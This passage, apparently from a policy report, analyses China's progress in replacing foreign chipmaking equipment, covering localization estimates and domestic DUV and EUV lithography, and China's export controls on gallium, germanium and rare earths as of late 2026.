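A localization rate classifies a machine by its supplier, so it can count a machine full of American technology as Chinese. The parts inside Chinese machines are harder to trace. American Affairs notes that the October 2022 controls also restricted American supplies to Chinese toolmakers, to keep them from replacing the foreign leaders, which suggests that these toolmakers needed American parts. Ownership can also mislead. Chinese companies hold 35% of the small market for machines that strip off used photoresist, but the leader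 among them is Mattson, an American-based firm that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016.

### Why estimates of the Chinese share differ

The industry association put the overall localization rate at 35% in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2% for 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% by 2030.

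The most likely explanation is that the association counts machines, while Yole, a market-research firm, measures their value. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, describes the 35% as a share of tools installed, which is consistent with counting machines. Suppose a fab buys 50 Chinese machines at $2 million each and 50 foreign ones at $10 million each. Half of its machines are Chinese, but they account for only 17% of the $600 million total. The foreign machines a fab still needs tend to be the expensive ones, so counting machines will usually give a higher Chinese share than measuring their value.

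The 35% probably describes machines installed during 2025, not all the machines in China's fabs. If a quarter of all machines were Chinese at the start of the year and half of the new ones were Chinese, the fabs would have had to add about 67 machines for every 100 they already had to raise the Chinese share to 35%. Even if every new machine had been Chinese, they would have had to add about 15 for every 100.

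The same ambiguity affects the 50% rule, because Reuters does not specify whether officials calculate the share by number of machines or by their value. The fab in the example would barely meet the rule by number but fall far short by value.

### Immersion lithography machines from Shanghai

In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. Reuters relied on a single unnamed source, but corporate records show that two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan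 of capital, and that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier. The source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

Later reports suggest faster progress. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), the Financial Times reported in September a target of 12 machines by the end of the year, but attributed it to Yuliangsheng. The two targets probably include some of the same machines, so adding them would overstate the total. For comparison, China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or about 45 a year.

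SMIC and Huawei are testing Yuliangsheng's machines on chips simpler than the AI processors the machines are ultimately meant to make, and SMIC still relies on ASML's machines for production. JP Morgan analysts wrote in July that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones suited to high-volume manufacturing. Such machines have to work quickly and reliably over thousands of wafer runs, and align patterns precisely enough for multiple patterning.

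Some of the machines also have important foreign parts. The Financial Times's sources said Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and the sources suggested the lenses could have come from the second-hand market. If so, the supply of used lenses would limit how many machines Yuliangsheng can build.

A machine's light source might make it dependent on the United States, although German lenses alone do not. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's San Diego-based subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for DUV light sources. A machine with a Cymer source would fail the test for a US-free production line. Huawei has invested in RSLaser, a Chinese alternative, and in a lens maker. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan describes Huawei's role as project management, since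 the work involves thousands of suppliers and customers.

SMEE's record is a reason for caution. It introduced a 28 nm immersion machine in late 2023, but Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* found that the best machines on SMEE's website were still 90 nm models without immersion. A post on the Chinese site East Money claims SMEE said in 2026 that the 28 nm machine was in the last stage of customer testing.

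Even a mediocre Chinese machine would be useful if foreign supply stopped. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies. It would also ban servicing the machines they already have, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

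China has also built a prototype EUV machine, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people familiar with the project said a team of former ASML engineers finished it in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. By December 2025 it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

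The machine contains foreign parts. The team took some from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. Two sources said the team also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The machine's main weakness is its optics. EUV machines focus light with mirrors that take Zeiss months to make, and the team has struggled to get comparable ones.

No working chip has been reported since then. In October 2026 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month the startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with 90% Chinese components and an output of just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production machines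 use sources of about 250 watts or more. A weaker source requires longer exposures, which limits how many wafers a machine can process in an hour. Langdao Silex expects to need another three to five years to commercialise its light source.

In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) quotes two South Korean professors who see other motives for such announcements, including attracting funds and persuading Washington that its controls are futile. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, recalled the excitement over a Chinese DUV machine a few years ago but had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

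Forecasts for both technologies vary widely, partly because they refer to different milestones:

| Source | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government goal, per Reuters | – | Working chips by 2028 |
| People close to the EUV project, per Reuters | – | Working chips by 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026, per TrendForce | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within a decade |
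| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale use, 2032–2038 | Machines for 5 nm chips in large-scale use, 2037–2044 |

The AI Futures Project based its dates on ASML's history. It judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be roughly level with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7 nm in 2015, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion machines in 2018. Adding those gaps of 8 and 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second method, which starts from SMEE's early history, widens the range to 2032 to 2038.

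UBS expects China to make immersion lithography machines in volume by 2031. It places Chinese lithography roughly where ASML was in 2004, the year ASML shipped its first immersion machine. China could therefore meet UBS's forecast and still need several more years to make machines good enough for 7 nm.

A forecast based on one company's history could easily be wrong. China could move faster than ASML did because its engineers already know which approaches worked and can take ASML machines apart, and some of them used to work at ASML. AI could also speed up the software and simulation work, though the AI Futures Project considers the size of the speedup very uncertain. On the other hand, ASML could rely on the world's best suppliers and on customers such as TSMC to help it test machines. Executives and academics in China's chip industry have proposed a target of stable 14 nm production and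 a trial 7 nm line by about 2030, using only Chinese equipment. Such a trial line could come years before the large-scale production that the AI Futures Project forecasts.

### Did US controls cause the substitution?

The CSIS analysis of China's localization drive argues that US controls brought Chinese toolmakers customers that subsidies had failed to attract. Despite years of state support, the toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls. A former Naura employee similarly told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC preferred American equipment and barely gave Chinese companies a chance until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice.

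Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, disagrees. It points out that China's policy of replacing foreign equipment predates the controls (the Big Fund invested in AMEC in 2015) and that China made its greatest progress in areas without controls. Three of Reuters' sources on the EUV project said export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* likewise concludes that the controls significantly set back China's AI chips.

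US export controls could have helped Chinese toolmakers and hurt Chinese chipmakers at the same time. If SMIC has to buy an etcher from Naura because it cannot get a better one from Lam, Naura's sales rise while SMIC's yield may fall.

The timing suggests that Chinese toolmakers would have grown more slowly without the controls. China's share of the world market for polishing machines rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the first broad controls, whereas the subsidies had begun in 2014. The evidence is weaker for 2025, because by then the 50% rule was also pushing fabs towards Chinese suppliers.

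A better test is which foreign suppliers lost business. A policy of buying Chinese should hurt Japanese and Dutch toolmakers as well as American ones, but fear of US sanctions should hurt American ones most. CSIS's interviews about fabs designing out US equipment support the sanctions explanation. The equipment part of CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* concludes that the controls "turbocharged" this effort. CSET's market data are mixed. American companies lost 7 percentage points of market share in polishing tools, but their share of deposition tools held steady while Japan lost about as much as China gained. The data cover the whole world, so they do not show what happened inside China.

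Fabs also kept buying foreign machines where the rules allowed. Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading foreign suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. Some of this was probably stockpiling ahead of tighter controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that Chinese companies were aggressively buying advanced DUV machines, which the rules barred only particular firms from buying. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that SMIC and Huawei were still acquiring older immersion machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales has since fallen, from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second.

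Lithography shows most clearly that export controls alone do not create substitutes. China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, yet it has replaced less foreign equipment in lithography than in etching, deposition or polishing. The controls brought new customers to Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing because, after years of state support, those companies already had machines that fabs could use. SMEE had no comparable machine for lithography.

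## China's export controls on chip materials, from gallium to rare earths

Chinese fabs still need foreign machines, whose makers in turn rely on metals from China. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required export licences for a growing list of these metals. In October 2025 it also announced rules for some goods made outside China, but it has suspended these rules until January 2027.

### What the metals do

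Processors and memory chips consist mainly of silicon. Gallium goes into more specialised chips, such as those that handle radio signals in phones or switch high voltages in electric-car chargers. Manufacturers add germanium to the silicon in some fast transistors and to the glass in optical fibres.

Rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals, matter more for the machines. Etching machines use plasma, an electrically charged gas, which also eats away at the machines' own parts. Particles that flake off can ruin the chips below, so toolmakers coat the parts with materials such as yttrium oxide, as *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026) explains. Dysprosium and terbium help the magnets in precision motors stay strong when hot. Several rare earths also serve as sputtering targets, plates that a deposition machine bombards to knock loose atoms, which then coat the wafer.

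China's hold on these metals comes more from refining than from mining. Producers extract traces of gallium as a by-product of refining aluminium ore, an industry that China dominates. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to a US Geological Survey figure in Space Daily's *China produces about 99 percent of the world's raw gallium* (2026).

Rare earths occur together in ore and are so alike that separating them can take hundreds of rounds of chemical extraction. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which include yttrium, dysprosium and terbium. Myanmar mines a lot of yttrium but has long sent its ore to China for processing. Even MP Materials, the main American producer, had help from a Chinese company in developing its Mountain Pass mine in 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer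 Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*.

### Licences and a ban, 2023 to April 2025

The first export licence requirements, covering eight gallium products and six germanium products, took effect on 1 August 2023, according to Deloitte's *China export controls on gallium and germanium related items*. Buyers stocked up beforehand. Chinese customs data in the state newspaper Global Times show 7.58 tonnes of gallium exports in July, almost five times the June figure, and none in August, because officials needed time to review licence applications. Licence requirements for antimony, which is used in chips and for military purposes, followed in September 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *China implements new export controls on antimony and superhard materials* (2024).

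China's Commerce Ministry, MOFCOM, issued the first outright ban on 3 December 2024. Its *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) prohibits exports of dual-use items, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses, to American military users. It also bans, in principle, any sale of dual-use gallium, germanium or antimony items to the United States, and threatens legal action against anyone in a third country who passes such goods on to American buyers. Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* describes this broad ban on re-exports as new in Chinese rules.

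On 4 April 2025, MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* introduced export licensing for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The controls apply to exports to every country and cover metals, alloys, oxides, sputtering targets and some magnets. They do not cover electronic products made from those magnets, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls*. Licensing gives officials more flexibility than a ban, because they can slow or speed up shipments to a particular country without announcing a new policy.

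### The October 2025 rules

MOFCOM published several notices on 9 October 2025. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 57 号* (2025) extended the licences to five more rare earths, and Notice 62 restricted exports of Chinese rare-earth technology. Notice 61 was the most far-reaching because it applied to companies outside mainland China. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), these companies would need a Chinese licence to ship goods to any country other than China in three cases:

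- The goods are rare-earth magnets, sputtering targets, or parts containing the magnets, and listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of their value.
- The goods are on the notice's list, and a foreign company made them with Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths or for making magnets.
- The goods are on the list and come from China in the first place.

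The technology clause in MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025) applies to products made with Chinese technology, although CSET's English translation applies it to products that use Chinese rare earths. Under the original wording, a refinery in Brazil that processed Brazilian ore by a Chinese method would need a licence to export listed metals.

The 0.1% threshold is so low that a $10 million Japanese chipmaking machine would meet it with just $10,000 of listed Chinese material, such as dysprosium in its motors. The manufacturer would then need China's permission to sell the machine to Samsung in South Korea, but not to SMIC in China. Under the usual US threshold of 25%, the same machine would need to contain $2.5 million of controlled American content.

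The notice lists parts and modules rather than whole machines, but the attached compliance form extends the 0.1% test to any product that can work independently. The test counts the value of the metal, not of the finished magnet, and the notice does not specify which price to use. Dysprosium now costs about 20 times as much abroad as in China, so metal worth $1,000 at Chinese prices could be worth $20,000 at foreign ones, and the choice of price could determine whether the machine falls under the rule. Yttrium oxide does not count toward the 0.1%, so protective coatings made of it would not by themselves bring an etching machine under the rule.

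Under Notice 61, MOFCOM would also review licence applications case by case if the goods were for developing or making logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the machines and materials to produce them. The same would apply to goods for AI research with potential military uses. These reviews would give Chinese officials a say in supplies to all the leading chipmakers. MOFCOM would normally refuse licences for military users, companies on China's control lists, and subsidiaries in which those companies hold at least 50%.

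*China tightens export controls on rare earths*, by the law firm CMS, compares the two main clauses of Notice 61 to US rules, matching the 0.1% test with the de minimis threshold and the technology clause with the foreign direct product rule. The US threshold is sometimes lower than 25%, and *De minimis U.S. content*, a regulation from the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), lists goods with no minimum, including some powerful computers that contain controlled American chips. The US rules also cover far more kinds of technology than Notice 61, which covers only rare earths and products made with them.

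### What is in force in December 2026

China suspended the October 2025 rules that November, after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump in South Korea. The clauses on Chinese content and Chinese technology were due to start on 1 December 2025, so they have never taken effect. On 9 November 2026 MOFCOM extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it also extended the suspension of the ban on sales to the US, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

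| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) and antimony (2024) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US (December 2024) | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Rules on foreign-made goods, five more rare earths and rare-earth technology (October 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

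The newsletter Global Rift reported no further change on 1 December in *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). American buyers can import gallium again, but their Chinese suppliers still need a licence for each sale.

### Prices, shortages and new supply

The controls have had the strongest effect on yttrium. In November 2026 yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China, a 125-fold difference, according to figures from the price agency Argus cited by 王. Terbium cost about 8 times as much abroad as in China, and gallium 12 times. These gaps are better evidence that the controls are working than the price rise alone, because a worldwide shortage would have raised prices in China too.

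China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. The April 2025 licences explain only part of the drop. According to *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (吳, 2026), China tightened controls on exports to Japan again in January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister made remarks about Taiwan. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reported in June that China had also stopped gallium exports to Japan for four months before resuming them.

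Exports to the United States have been erratic even during the truce. China shipped about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide there in March 2026, none in May or June, and some again in July. Magnet shipments to the US have held up better, totaling 512 tonnes in August, only 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

Two North American coating companies told Reuters in February that they had paused some production because they lacked yttrium. But the Japanese memory maker Kioxia reported no disruption by November. Stocks held by suppliers and manufacturers may be delaying the effect on chip production.

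Japan has turned to South Korea, the United States and several other countries for yttrium, but its total imports still fell by about 70%. Much of the replacement material probably came from China originally, since almost nobody else can refine it. The head of the mining company Aclara thinks most yttrium now on sale outside China left the country before the controls began. Chinese suppliers with licences hesitate to ship because a customer might resell to a restricted user. The amount of smuggling is unknown. Since July 2026 MOFCOM has offered rewards for tips about illegal exports, including those routed through third countries, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026).

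New refineries will take years to make up the shortfall. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028, and France's Solvay expects its first raw material from a Brazilian mine the same year. Japan's Shin-Etsu plans to spend at least 35 billion yen on a plant that can refine 16 rare earths. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide in November 2026, but it came from a demonstration plant. The United States will depend on China for rare earths well into the 2030s, according to *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi* (Gleason, 2026).

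Price is another obstacle to building yttrium refineries outside China. All the yttrium mined in 2025 would be worth only about $90 million to $140 million at Chinese prices. A refinery that sold at today's European price would lose 99% of its revenue if China lifted its controls and the foreign price fell to the Chinese level. Private investors therefore have reason to want a guaranteed price or government support before building one.

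### Retaliation or national security

The Chinese government justifies the controls on security grounds. It cited national security and "international obligations such as non-proliferation" in the April 2025 announcement, and gave much the same reasons for the December 2024 ban. China's commerce ministry also calls controls on dual-use rare-earth products a common international practice, according to *Ministry of Commerce*, from the Shanghai metals-data firm SMM.

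The metals do have military uses, from radar to missile guidance, and the ban on sales to American military users has stayed in force while China suspended the one on civilian sales. That is what a policy based on security would look like. The timing of the measures fits retaliation better:

| US or EU action | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: US controls on chips and chipmaking machines | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US |
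| 2 April 2025: US tariffs on most countries | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths |
| 30 September 2025: US Affiliates Rule | 9 October 2025: Notice 61 and related rules |
| 8 June 2026: US expands its list of Chinese military companies | 22 June 2026: dual-use export ban on 10 US organisations |
| 23 July 2026: EU sanctions on 14 Chinese and Hong Kong companies | 24 July 2026: dual-use export ban on 14 EU organisations |

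The June list includes MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to SMM's *China Hits Back*, so it also targets companies trying to end China's dominance in rare earths. The July list includes InPACT, a French maker of wafers for optical chips, according to SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

The suspensions are stronger evidence of bargaining. In November 2025 the US suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would extend US restrictions to companies at least half-owned by those on the Entity List. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends that suspension to 10 January 2027, when China's suspension also ends. A MOFCOM spokesperson also sought an exchange with Europe in October 2026, offering to keep helping with rare-earth licences and asking in return for progress on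 European licences for Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Security may explain why China chose these metals and refuses military buyers, but bargaining better explains when it tightens and relaxes the rules.

### Effects on the self-sufficiency effort

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the clearest benefit to Chinese chip companies, since the rule would have covered subsidiaries of SMIC and Huawei that are not on the US Entity List. The rare-earth controls probably helped secure the suspension, but the same truce included tariffs and other concessions, so it is unclear how much the controls contributed.

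China's export controls have not deterred every new US restriction. On 19 November 2026, ten days after both governments extended their suspensions, the US imposed further controls on advanced chips. These cover Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in foreign data centers and the design and manufacture of advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week after the threat, the ministry instead extended its suspension of the gallium ban.

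China may be holding back because restricting exports gradually weakens its leverage. Every shortage gives foreign governments a reason to pay for refineries that could not compete with China's on price. But few of those plants will produce much before 2028, so for now the controls strengthen China's bargaining position more than they weaken it.

The export controls can also hurt Chinese fabs directly. The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku planned to buy yttrium in China, process it in Japan into coating material for chipmaking machines, and sell the material to Chinese customers. It opened a sales office in Shenyang in April 2026, but by August it had no yttrium to spare for exports to China. The shortage could help Chinese rivals take over this business, as 虎嗅网's *比中国贵125倍，欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (2026) points out, though customers would first have to approve their coatings.
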